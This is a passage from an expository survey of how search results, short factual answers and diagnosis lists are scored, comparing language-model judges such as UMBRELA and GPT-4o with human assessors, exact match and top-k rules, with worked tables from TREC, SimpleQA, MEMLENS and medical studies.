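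The researchers tested UMBRELA on the contests of 2019 to 2023. Its kappa with the NIST assessors was 0.31 to 0.37 on the four-grade scale and 0.42 to 0.50 on yes-or-no relevance, while tau between the system rankings from the two sets of judgments was 0.87 to 0.94. On the 2019 contest, kappa was 0.36 on four grades and 0.50 on yes or no, well above what Parry and colleagues' human assessors reached when they re-judged the same collection. But the two studies sampled the passages differently, which affects kappa. The original judgments had also been public for years, so they may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

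### The 2024 track

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, reduced that second risk by using new queries. They worked with TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for passages and a language model writes an answer that cites them. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs for the search part, which used 301 queries that the organisers took from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline.

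NIST's assessors judged passages for 27 queries in the traditional way. For another 29 queries, they judged only passages that UMBRELA had graded above 0. For 30 more, they did the same but could also see UMBRELA's grades. UMBRELA graded passages for all 301 queries by itself. The table shows the average number of passages at each grade for the 27 traditional queries.

| Grade | NIST assessors | UMBRELA |
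|---|---|---|
| 0, not relevant | 172 | 108 |
| 1, on the topic but no answer | 73 | 115 |
| 2, highly relevant | 57 | 77 |
| 3, perfectly relevant | 27 | 33 |

UMBRELA accepted 31% more passages than the human assessors when only the top two grades counted, and 43% more when grade 1 also counted. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, it gave the top grade to a document on recycling batteries and light bulbs, which the assessor had rejected. The assessors were sometimes more lenient than UMBRELA. One gave the top grade to a document about people of Eastern European heritage for a query about cancer rates on "the east coast".

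| Measure | Tau, scores averaged over 27 queries | Tau for a single query, on average |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG, first 20 results | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG, first 100 results | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall, first 100 results | 0.929 | 0.829 |

A tau of 0.890 means that about 160 of the 2,926 pairs of runs changed order. The rankings for single queries were much less alike, so UMBRELA is a poor tool for finding out why a system failed on a particular query.

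Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA can replace assessors for ranking runs, and that combining assessors with UMBRELA brings no obvious benefit. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker, because each way of combining them covered different queries. When assessors saw UMBRELA's grades, the average per-query tau rose from 0.553 to 0.718, but the assessors may have been following those grades.

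The study also had no second human assessor to compare UMBRELA with. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) makes that comparison for a different task, matching images with text. OpenAI's o3 reached a kappa of 0.57 to 0.61 with each of three annotators, who reached 0.64 to 0.68 with each other. Its kappa with their majority vote was 0.65, which on its own would have suggested that o3 agreed with the annotators as well as they agreed with each other.

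### Errors of one grade

*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, from October 2026, compares reference grades with those given by Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that chooses among fixed options instead of writing text. Across four collections, Jev matched the reference grade exactly 53% to 65% of the time, and at least 94% of its grades were within one step of it.

Language models produced the reference grades for two of the collections, so the two that experts graded are the better test. On one, rules issued by Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, Jev graded 35% of the documents too high and 10% too low, but on the other, legislative proposals, it graded 15% too high and 20% too low.

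An error of one grade still matters if it crosses the line between relevant and not relevant. Jev was stricter than the experts when only fully relevant legislative proposals counted, accepting 2,027 to their 2,749. When partly relevant proposals counted too, it was more lenient, accepting 4,444 to their 4,162.

Jev's grades and the experts' grades ranked search systems similarly, but that result covers only nDCG and reciprocal rank. In earlier tests of model judges on Portuguese collections, including *NormasTCU* (2026), the rankings were similar on those measures but not on precision or recall in the first ten results.

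Agreement was much lower at TREC in 2025, when the queries became paragraphs with several subtopics and the grade depended on how many subtopics a passage covered. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares 36 sets of submitted grades with NIST's. The best set matched NIST's grades on 34% of the passages, with a kappa of 0.21, which implies that chance would produce a match on about 16%. Two other sets matched on 32%, but their kappa was about zero, so they did no better than chance.

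### Scoring an answer by its facts

A written answer can be partly right in many ways. For TREC's 2003 question-answering contest, NIST handled this by listing "nuggets", the separate facts that a good answer might contain. A good answer must include the "vital" nuggets, while "okay" ones are worth having but not essential. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) automated this process for the 2024 track. GPT-4o listed the nuggets from relevant passages, then judged whether each answer supported each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

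One query asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. These are five of the nuggets, with GPT-4o's verdicts on one answer:

| Nugget | Importance | Support in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Full |
| They waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | None |
| They exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partial |
| Their involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Full |
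| Their trade led to increased internal slavery | Okay | Partial |

The track's main score is strict and counts only vital nuggets:

$$V_{\text{strict}}=\frac{\text{vital nuggets with full support}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

If these five were the whole list, the answer would score 2/4 = 0.50. With half a point for partial support it would score 2.5/4 = 0.63, and with a full point 3/4 = 0.75.

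The choice of which nuggets to count can affect a score more than partial credit does. Of five nuggets from a list that NIST's assessors had edited, only one is vital, that African rulers sold slaves to European traders. The assessor judged that the same answer fully supported this nugget and did not support the other four. The answer scores 1 on these five if only vital nuggets count and 0.2 if all of them do.

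Pradeep and colleagues describe GPT-4o as stricter than the assessors, but whether it is stricter depends on how much credit partial support gets. The table pools all verdicts on the 36 queries with edited lists. Its last three rows are calculated from the first two.

| | NIST assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 35.6% | 27.2% |
| Partial support | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Score with no credit for partial support | 35.6% | 27.2% |
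| Score with half credit | 38.9% | 36.6% |
| Score with full credit | 42.2% | 45.9% |

Half credit nearly removes the difference, and full credit makes GPT-4o the more lenient judge.

Across 45 runs, the fully automatic ranking agreed with the ranking based on edited lists and human verdicts at a tau of 0.887 on vital nuggets and 0.901 on all nuggets. When people wrote the lists from scratch, tau on vital nuggets fell to 0.727, partly because that test had only 20 queries. For single queries, tau averaged 0.490, but it rose to 0.662 when GPT-4o gave its verdicts using the edited lists instead of its own lists. Editing a list took an assessor about an hour per query, compared with two and a half hours for writing one.

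These scores measure only how many of the facts an answer contains. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) found that longer answers generally scored higher, so an answer may score higher partly because it uses more of the 400 words allowed.

In 2025 GPT-4.1 was a more lenient judge than NIST's assessors, even under strict scoring. Both checked the same 20 runs against the same edited nugget lists. In the scores Upadhyay and colleagues published, the average strict score on vital nuggets was 0.25 with human verdicts and 0.34 with the model's. Every run scored higher with the model's verdicts, by between 0.03 and 0.16. Both the model and the type of query had changed since 2024, so either could explain the reversal, but a correction for leniency estimated from the 2024 results would have made the 2025 scores worse.

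The 2025 track also had a looser score, which counts a subtopic as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its nuggets. Its effect on the ranking can be compared with that of changing the judge:

| Change from strict scoring by people | Average score | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swapped, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 gives the verdicts | 0.25 to 0.34 | 0.84 | 14 |
| Subtopics count instead of vital nuggets | 0.25 to 0.51 | 0.84 | 13 |

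The looser rule doubled the average score but changed the ranking no more than switching judges did. Still, one run fell from third place to ninth under the looser rule, and the top two swapped places when GPT-4.1 was the judge.

### Checking citations

An answer can contain the right facts but cite passages that don't support them. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had human assessors and GPT-4o compare each sentence of an answer with the first passage that sentence cited. The assessors and GPT-4o judged 6,742 pairs independently and gave the same verdict on 56% of them. GPT-4o found no support in 1,211 pairs, about half the human assessors' 2,338.

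| Credit for partial support | NIST assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 46% |
| Half (the track's rule) | 53% | 64% |
| Full | 65% | 82% |

GPT-4o was the more lenient judge under all three rules, and the gap widened from 5 points to 17 as partial support received more credit. One typical error was to report partial support when a passage shared the sentence's theme but supported nothing in it.

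Human mistakes caused some of the gap. Assessors overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and they may sometimes have relied on their own knowledge of the topic. Another person judged 537 of the disputed pairs afresh, agreeing with GPT-4o on just over half and with the original assessor on about a third. This supports GPT-4o only on the disputed pairs, and one person's verdicts don't settle who was right. A second model, Llama 3.1, also mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but the two models may share the same errors.

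Tau between the rankings of runs was above 0.79 in 2024. In 2025, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B was clearly more lenient towards one run than another. It raised the first run's share of supported sentences from the assessors' 0.48 to 0.79, which moved the run from 17th place to sixth, but raised the second run's share only from 0.78 to 0.82. The run with the best citations, according to both the assessors and the model, came last of the 20 on vital nuggets, so a well-cited answer can still leave out vital information.

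### Whether models can replace assessors

Before UMBRELA, Faggioli and colleagues set out both sides of the dispute over replacing human assessors in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023). They found a tau of 0.86 between rankings based on GPT-3.5's judgments and those based on human judgments, but still argued against abandoning human assessment because search systems exist to serve people.

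Ian Soboroff of NIST argued against model judges in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), although he also co-authored the study of the 2024 track. He considers judging a document's relevance the same task as retrieving it. If a model's grades count as the truth, no system can show that it is better than that model. For example, a system that returns ten relevant passages scores 80% if the judge wrongly rejects two, while a system that returns only passages the judge would accept scores 100%.

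Human judgments also limit the measured score of a system that makes fewer mistakes than the assessors. But anyone can run the judge model before ranking their results, while the NIST assessors' judgments aren't available in advance. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) describes a run that a team built to exploit this. The team collected documents from 15 preliminary runs and ranked them using GPT-4o's grades and comparisons. The run came fifth by UMBRELA's judgments and 28th by the assessors'.

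Honest developers could cause the same problem, because re-sorting results with UMBRELA does improve them. When Clarke and Dietz re-sorted every run in the 2024 track by UMBRELA's grades, the runs generally scored higher on human judgments too. But the gain was much larger on UMBRELA's own judgments. Twelve re-sorted runs had an nDCG above 0.95 on those judgments, but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human ones. Among the top 60 runs, tau between the UMBRELA and human rankings fell from about 0.84 to 0.63.

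Clarke and Dietz also object that bad runs inflate the overall tau, because any judge can recognise them. Among the 20 best runs, tau was only 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs swapped order. Researchers who claim an advance usually have to beat these top runs. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that chance may explain some of the differences, since the assessors had judged only 27 queries.

Chance seems to explain much of this disagreement in the 2025 scores. NIST's assessors and a group of models judged the same 22 queries, and both sets of judgments put the same ten runs at the top. Tau among those ten was again 0.51, with 11 of 45 pairs swapped, but no swapped pair differed by more than 0.018 in nDCG on the human judgments. Disagreements between human assessors had much the same effect in TREC's 2002 question-answering contest. But chance is a poor explanation for a run dropping from fifth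 place to 28th.

The best argument for using the model is that it can judge many queries. Going from 27 queries to 301 cuts the random error from the choice of queries by about 70%. It does not reduce bias towards systems that resemble the judge, and with less random error, a ranking distorted by that bias would look more certain than it should.

TREC began testing automatic judges in 2026 with TREC Auto-Judge, in which teams receive all the runs from a track and predict how those runs will score. Submissions closed on October 14, 2026. The proposal also includes keeping working copies of the participating software so that researchers can test it against attacks invented later.

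## Short factual answers from language models

The simplest way to grade a short factual answer is exact match. A program puts the answer into lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and accepts it only if the result is identical to an entry in the answer key. This rarely credits a wrong answer, but it rejects every right one that the key lacks. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about a former name of Beijing. The key contains "Peking", so the program rejects "Jicheng", which is also right.

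Exact match is more likely to reject a correct answer when it comes from a language model, because language models tend to answer in sentences. "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" doesn't match the reference answer "1995". *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) reports three scores for one small model's replies to 396 questions. The model got 0% by exact match, 8.8% if the reference answer had to appear somewhere in the reply as a whole word or phrase, and 10.4% if it could also appear inside a longer word. But the two looser rules would also credit a reply that names every candidate, because it contains the right one.

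### When people re-graded the answers

In the 2020 EfficientQA contest, question-answering systems competed under limits on their size. Each question had up to five reference answers. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) describes how three annotators then rated the systems' answers as definitely correct, possibly correct (right under some reading of the question) or definitely incorrect. Two votes out of three decided. All eight systems gained, and two pairs changed places:

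| System | Exact match | Definitely correct | At least possibly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft UnitedQA | 54.0% | 65.8% | 78.1% |
| Facebook Hybrid | 53.9% | 67.4% | 79.9% |
| UCLNLP-FB | 33.4% | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Naver RDR | 32.1% | 42.2% | 55.0% |

Two of the 28 pairs of systems swap order, which gives a tau of 0.86. The organisers say that human grading may change the order of systems that are about a point or less apart. That fits one of the swapped pairs, but in the other, Naver went from 1.4 points behind UCLNLP-FB to 7.6 ahead on the most lenient count. UCLNLP-FB finds the most similar question in a store of question-answer pairs and returns its answer. The store included the contest's practice questions, so the system's answers may have been more likely to match the answer key's wording.

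The annotators agreed less about the lenient standard than about the strict one. Kappa was 0.71 for whether an answer was definitely correct and 0.53 for whether it was at least possibly correct. The organisers report that the ranking stayed the same on unambiguous questions, but their figures show one change, with UnitedQA dropping from second place to third. UnitedQA and the system that overtook it are less than a point apart in both rankings.

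Kamalloo and colleagues found much larger changes when they included a general language model. They judged 12 systems' answers to 301 questions from a popular benchmark. Ten were specialised question-answering systems, and the other two were versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. One of the InstructGPT versions was first given 64 example questions with their answers. In the table below, the last column is the second divided by the third.

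| System | Exact match | Human verdicts | Share of right answers that exact match accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 18% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 45% |
| EMDR², best by exact match | 53.2% | 73.1% | 73% |
| DPR, weakest specialised system | 45.9% | 58.8% | 78% |

InstructGPT with examples rose from 11th place under exact match to first under human grading. Tau between the two rankings was 0.23. Without the two InstructGPT entries it would be about 0.65, because they account for 17 of the 24 pairs that changed order. Exact match was much stricter with some systems than with others because it penalised them for how they phrased their answers. TREC's hand-written answer patterns worked better on questions from its 2002 contest, where human grading moved only the two InstructGPT entries in the ranking.

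Exact match had rejected 493 right answers. Half of them meant the same as the reference answer. A fifth answered questions with many possible answers, such as one asking for an example of a government monopoly, and 15% were more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". The rest came from ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key.

The questions also affect how much the ranking changes. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compares string matching with human grading for five systems, including GPT-4. Switching between the two methods changed the order of three of the ten pairs of systems on one set of questions, but none on TriviaQA.

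Model judges recognise paraphrases, but early ones were easily misled by detailed wrong answers. When Kamalloo and colleagues used InstructGPT as the judge, it scored the version without examples at 77.1% and the version with examples at 67.8%, although people had ranked them the other way round. The version without examples wrote longer replies, and 47 of its 86 wrong answers contained statements that the researchers could not trace to a source. InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47 answers, while GPT-4 accepted nine.

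### Hedges, lists and numbers that are slightly off

OpenAI's SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions, avoids some of these problems by requiring each question to have a single indisputable answer (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). For example, question writers had to ask "which city" instead of "where". A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

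A person who hadn't worked on the questions answered 1,000 of them to check their quality. The model judge rejected 56 of the answers, 15 of which were right. If all the answers it accepted were right, it wrongly rejected about 1.6% of the right ones. Another 28 rejections revealed faults in the questions or the key. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

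In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had the judge grade each reply ten times with high randomness to find replies that were hard to grade. They read the replies whose grades varied most and then rewrote parts of the judge's instructions.

| Reply | Original rules | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer with "I'm not sure" | Correct | Correct |
| Several candidates, then a clear choice of the right one | Incorrect | Correct |
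| Several candidates and no choice | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| One of two required names | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| One of two names, admitting that the other is unknown | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| 8,333 when the reference is 8,282 | Incorrect | Correct |
| "More than 50k" when the reference is 120k | Not attempted | Not attempted |

Moving a reply from "incorrect" to "not attempted" raises the main score, although the reply still earns no credit. With c correct replies, i incorrect and n not attempted, that score is

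$$F=\frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

A model with 40 correct and 60 incorrect replies scores 40%. If 20 of the incorrect replies list candidates without choosing one, the revised rules raise its score to 80/(80 + 80 + 20), or 44%. Haas and colleagues made this change so that listing guesses would never be graded "correct". The change achieves that, but a list now lowers the score less than a single wrong answer does.

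A model's score also depends heavily on how the metric counts questions the model declines to answer. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. Among 13 models, it ranked second by the share of attempted questions it got right, seventh by F-score, and ninth by the share of all questions it got right.

The original rule for numbers required a match to the last significant figure of the reference, but one worked example in the instructions broke that rule by accepting 1.75 for a height of 1.73 m. The revised rule accepts a range for each number. Counts up to 50 generally need an exact match, numbers up to about 10,000 can be off by about 1%, and larger ones by about 5%. This raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5% to 58.4%, or about 20 more correct answers. Some ranges are generous. For a question about the exact number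 of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the judge has to accept anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157.

The rules still vary. The judge in *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a set of questions about recent news, uses the original rules, including the one for numbers. *Cortex* (2026) grades SimpleQA itself with shorter instructions. Its judge is told to mark incomplete answers as incorrect and vague ones as not attempted, and has no rule for approximate numbers. Two results labelled "SimpleQA" are therefore comparable only if the judges had the same instructions.

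### How stable is the top of the table?

*MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) includes an unusually large check of a model judge. The benchmark tests how well AI systems remember long conversations that contain images, and the judge was Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B. Some questions have answers that a program can check by fixed rules, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. The researchers applied such rules to 12,234 answers from 34 systems and compared the results with the judge's verdicts.

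The average score was 42.3% under the judge and 37.8% under the rules. The judge credited answers that were wrong under the rules in 5.4% of all cases and rejected right ones in 1.0%. Since 62.2% of the answers were wrong, the judge credited about 9% of the wrong answers (5.4/62.2) and rejected about 3% of the right ones. The gap between the two scores varied widely by type of question. When systems had to put events in order, the judge credited nearly correct sequences, and the average score rose from 15.0% under the rules to 27.5% under the judge. On sums of money, it rose only from 5.5% to 6.8%.

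Ren and colleagues conclude that the judge's leniency doesn't reorder the top of the leaderboard. The top five are indeed the same under both methods. Four of them are Qwen models, and they keep their places when the judge isn't a Qwen model, which also supports this conclusion. But only seven of the top ten are the same, and the rank correlation across all 34 systems is 0.78.

That correlation is Spearman's, which depends on how many places each system moves. With 34 systems, a value of 0.78 means a typical (root-mean-square) move of about six and a half places. It usually corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.6, far below Voorhees's threshold of 0.9. The audit therefore supports a claim about the five best systems but contradicts any broader claim that the judge's leniency doesn't affect the ranking.

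The three systems that dropped out of the top ten all wrote long justifications, which the judge credited and the fixed rules rejected. Such rules can reject a right answer within an explanation, so some of the 5.4% may not be false credit. But people who checked a separate sample of 484 verdicts also found the judge lenient, with 29 answers wrongly credited and two wrongly rejected.

A second model judge would not have revealed the problem. When GPT-5.4-mini re-graded a sample of 800 answers, its rank correlation with the first judge was 0.97, presumably because both tend to accept the same kinds of near miss. The rules also couldn't check free-form answers, which 362 of the benchmark's 789 questions require. In the human sample, the largest group of false credits came from these questions, where the judge had accepted partial matches.

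### A lenient key that favours one method

*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, September 2026) compared ways of helping language models answer questions about a payments database. The models wrote their queries in SQL, the standard database language. One method let the model look up documentation as needed, and another pasted the whole manual into the prompt. The answer key for the benchmark, DABStep, is secret, so Ye rebuilt one from earlier entrants' answers that the official grader had marked correct.

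Ye then submitted both methods' answers from one model, GLM, for official grading. On the 332 hard questions with a rebuilt answer, the look-up method had 193 correct by the rebuilt key but 174 by the official one, a difference of 5.7 points. The pasted-manual method's score fell by 3.0 points. In all 19 disagreements for the look-up method, the rebuilt key accepted a value that the official key rejected.

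Rounding can make the same answer correct under one answer key and wrong under another. The scoring program rounds the answer and the key's value to the precision of the less precise one. If the rebuilt key has 219.4 and the official key has 219.36, an answer of 219.41 is correct under the rebuilt key but wrong under the official one.

The rebuilt key exaggerated the look-up method's lead by 2.7 points. That hardly matters here, because the official lead was 33 points on all the hard questions, but an error of that size could reverse the ranking of two close methods. For example, if two methods had true scores of 51% and 52%, and the key added 5.7 points to the first and 3.0 to the second, the worse method would score 56.7% and the better one 55.0%.

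The stronger method gained more from the rebuilt key, even though the weaker one had more wrong answers to credit. The key credited about 12% of the stronger method's wrong answers, compared with about 4% for the pasted manual. A method that usually applies the right rule may also come close more often when it fails, so a tolerant key would credit a larger share of its wrong answers.

With other models, the leniency could favour the weaker method. Ye found that between 10.5% and 40.5% of each method's credited answers differed from the rebuilt key and needed the program's tolerance. The two methods differed most with Claude Sonnet 5, where the share was 40.5% for the pasted manual and 10.6% for the look-up method. Ye's estimated correction widens the look-up method's lead on that model from 44.6 to 46.0 points. Across 12 comparisons, the estimated corrections range from −2.8 to +1.4 points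 and the leads are at least 13.7 points, so the corrections are too small to change the study's conclusions. However, they all use a conversion rate measured with one method on one model.

A scorer that is too strict can also distort a comparison. In a 12-question pilot, Ye used a home-made scorer stricter than the official one. It gave the look-up method a statistically significant advantage that the official rules didn't support. That method's documentation specifies an answer format, while models using the other methods had to improvise one.

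### Wrong answers that the model half knows

One argument for lenient grading is that a model may know the answer to a question it gets wrong. Rana tested this in June 2026 (*The Shape of Wisdom*) with four small open models and 2,256 factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of. Each model first answered each question without options, then answered it again with four options, shown in four different orders. Rana counted a wrong open answer as a near miss if the model picked the right option in at least three of the four orders.

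| Model | Open questions answered correctly | Errors followed by the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48% | 6% |

A model that made a new random guess each time would pass this test about 5% of the time, so the smallest model's 6% is hardly evidence of knowledge. A model that stuck to one arbitrary option would pass 25% of the time. The three larger models did much better than that, so they probably knew something about the answer, though hints such as a Japanese-sounding name may have helped them choose.

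The models' internal states also support this. For each possible answer, Rana averaged a model's internal states over the questions it had answered that way. When a model answered wrongly but later picked the right option, the right answer's average was typically the closest or second closest to the model's state when it gave the wrong answer. For other errors, the right answer typically ranked fourth to eighth.

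These errors don't count as near misses in grading. If a model answers "Chile" and the person is Argentine, no competent judge would accept the answer, even if the model ranked "Argentina" a close second. An answer that a lenient judge does accept may be only a vague guess. Giving credit for answers that look close therefore doesn't measure this hidden knowledge. A multiple-choice test does, and a top-k score might, since the right answer is often ranked second.

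Whether recognised answers should count depends on how the model is used. Counting them would raise Llama-3.1-8B's score from 63% to roughly 85%. The higher figure could be fair for someone who wants help choosing from an existing shortlist. Someone who can only ask the open question will get a wrong answer 37% of the time, or slightly less because the model sometimes hedges or declines.

### Answer keys are pools too

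Kamalloo and colleagues had annotators judge the 12 systems' answers, added the accepted answers to the key, and scored the systems again. This corrects the key for those 12 systems but, as with TREC's pools, a later system gets no credit for a right answer that none of them gave.

Some later systems would be at a much greater disadvantage than others. The 12 systems gave 3,612 answers to the 301 questions, but only 1,490 of these were distinct, because the specialised systems often gave the same short answer. The key would therefore already contain many of the answers from a new specialised system, but few from a language model that writes sentences.

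TREC checked for such bias by pretending that one team had never taken part. The same check here would remove the answers that only one system contributed and then score that system again. InstructGPT without examples would probably fall from 71.4% most of the way back to its original 12.6%, since few other systems would have written the same sentences. A system with the same ability and style that arrived a year later would initially get that lower score.

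Using a language model as the judge prevents most false rejections caused by wording, but not those caused by correct answers missing from the answer key. About a fifth of exact match's false rejections came from questions with many possible answers, and InstructGPT and GPT-4, used as judges, still rejected about half of those answers. They also did little better than exact match when the key was wrong.

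A fair comparison requires people to review a new system's rejected answers as carefully as they reviewed those of earlier systems. Kamalloo and colleagues hid from the annotators which system had given each answer and whether that answer was already in the answer key. But they used the verdicts only to add answers to the key, so the review could raise scores but not lower them. Letting annotators also remove wrong answers would make the key more accurate, and new systems would then be graded against fewer old mistakes.

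## Lists of possible diagnoses

A doctor who can't yet tell what is wrong with a patient draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings, usually with the most likely first. The doctor uses this list to choose the next questions and tests. Medicine uses top-k scores because a correct diagnosis in fourth place can still lead to the right test.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, describes a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 fixed on a side effect of antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and reached the wrong diagnosis. A Microsoft system that makes the model keep a ranked list of hypotheses considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the correct diagnosis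 for $795.

Evaluators scored lists of possible diagnoses long before language models. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a systematic review, collects results for earlier programs, which had the correct diagnosis among their first ten in 44% to 78% of cases. In two studies, the correct diagnosis came first in 23% and 28% of cases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, chose lists of five diagnoses to cover the plausible alternatives without giving clinicians too much to review.

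### Google's study of 302 cases

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested AMIE, a Google language model with extra medical training, on 302 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published as difficult puzzles, each with a definitive answer. AMIE and twenty general internists wrote lists of possible diagnoses. Two internists worked on each case, first without help. Then one, chosen at random, could use search engines and reference works, while the other could use those and AMIE. A specialist who had read the full case, including the answer, graded all the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

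| Source of the list | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis among up to ten |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the gaps depend on k. AMIE led the unaided clinicians at every k from 1 to 10. Its lead grew from 13 points at k = 1 to 26 at k = 10, although its score was about 1.8 times theirs at both. Its lead over clinicians with search grew from 5 points to 15.

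The choice of k matters most for judging whether the model helps doctors. Clinicians with AMIE were only 0.9 points, or about three cases, ahead of those with search when only the first diagnosis counted, but 7.3 points ahead when the whole list counted. AMIE seems to have helped clinicians think of the right diagnosis much more than it helped them put it first. The table somewhat understates that help, because the clinicians assigned to AMIE had started with worse lists. Using AMIE added the correct diagnosis to 73 lists and removed it from 11, while search added it to 37 and removed it from 12.

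Changing k also reversed the order of two models. When a model graded the answers to 70 of the cases, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored slightly higher than AMIE on the first diagnosis, though the difference could easily be chance. AMIE scored higher at every larger k, most clearly from k = 3 onwards.

### Ten entries against six

The clinicians could also list up to ten diagnoses but needed only three. Their unaided lists had a median of six entries, while AMIE always gave ten. Because extra entries can earn credit by luck, McDuff and colleagues cut AMIE's list in each case to match the clinician's in length. They report that the shortened lists scored 59.4% and conclude that length gave AMIE no advantage. But the check is hard to interpret, because cutting a list can't raise its score, so 59.4% and the original 59.1% can't come from the same verdicts on the same cases.

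The scores for short lists are better evidence because every clinician gave at least three diagnoses, so both sides had the same number of guesses for k up to 3. AMIE still led on those scores. Its first diagnosis was correct almost as often as the clinicians' whole unaided lists included the correct one. AMIE's longer lists may have widened its 26-point lead, but they can't explain all of it.

The same applies to a companion study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), in which AMIE and primary care physicians each interviewed actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. The physicians listed 5.4 diagnoses on average and never fewer than three. Three specialists voted on whether each diagnosis was a match, and AMIE's top-k accuracy was significantly higher than the physicians' at every k from 1 to 10. AMIE also scored higher when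 a highly relevant diagnosis counted as a match.

### A scale for closeness

A list without the correct diagnosis can still contain something close to it. In *Differential Diagnosis Generators*, Bond, Schwartz and colleagues (2012) introduced a five-point scale for scoring how close a list comes, and used it to compare four diagnosis programs on 20 cases. The programs' average scores ranged from 1.70 to 3.45, and those with higher averages also had more exact matches.

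Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023), in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, applied the scale to GPT-4's lists for the 70 cases that McDuff and colleagues later reused. Their examples make the grades concrete:

| Score | What the list contains | Correct diagnosis | An entry on GPT-4's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The correct diagnosis | Brain inflammation from Behçet disease | Neuro-Behçet disease |
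| 4 | Something very close | Heart inflammation from *Listeria* bacteria | Lyme carditis |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped | Infection with *Erysipelothrix* bacteria | Skin infection with *Streptococcus* |
| 2 | Something related but unlikely to help | Inflammation from protein deposits in the brain's blood vessels | Autoimmune encephalitis |
| 0 | Nothing close | A rare form of dermatomyositis | Valley fever |

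This version of the scale gives 0 to lists with nothing related and has no score of 1. McDuff and colleagues gave those lists 1 instead, so averages from the two versions aren't comparable.

Many later studies reduce the scale to right or wrong, but they draw the line in different places. Kanjee and colleagues reported that GPT-4's list included the exact diagnosis in 64% of cases. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) also counts very close diagnoses, which adds six cases and raises GPT-4's score on the same set to 72.9%. OpenAI's newer o1-preview scored 88.6% under that rule. Comparing 88.6% with the original 64% would put the newer model's lead at 24 points instead of 16.

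*RareLens* (2026) counts only a score of 5 as correct. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Diagnostic Accuracy* doesn't use the scale and accepts a list if its entries are clinically relevant and could lead to appropriate treatment. *Performance evaluation of large language models*, a study of emergency patients, awards two points for a correct diagnosis. It awards one point for a near miss that wouldn't have changed the treatment, and also one point when the doctor or model suspects several conditions and only one is right.

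### Microsoft's cut-off

Nori and colleagues tie the line explicitly to treatment. They turned 304 of the journal's cases into step-by-step encounters. A system or a doctor starts with a few sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests, and finally commits to one diagnosis. OpenAI's o3 then compares it with the published answer, using a rubric that physicians wrote:

| Score | Diagnosis | Likely effect on care |
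|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same as the reference, or more specific | None |
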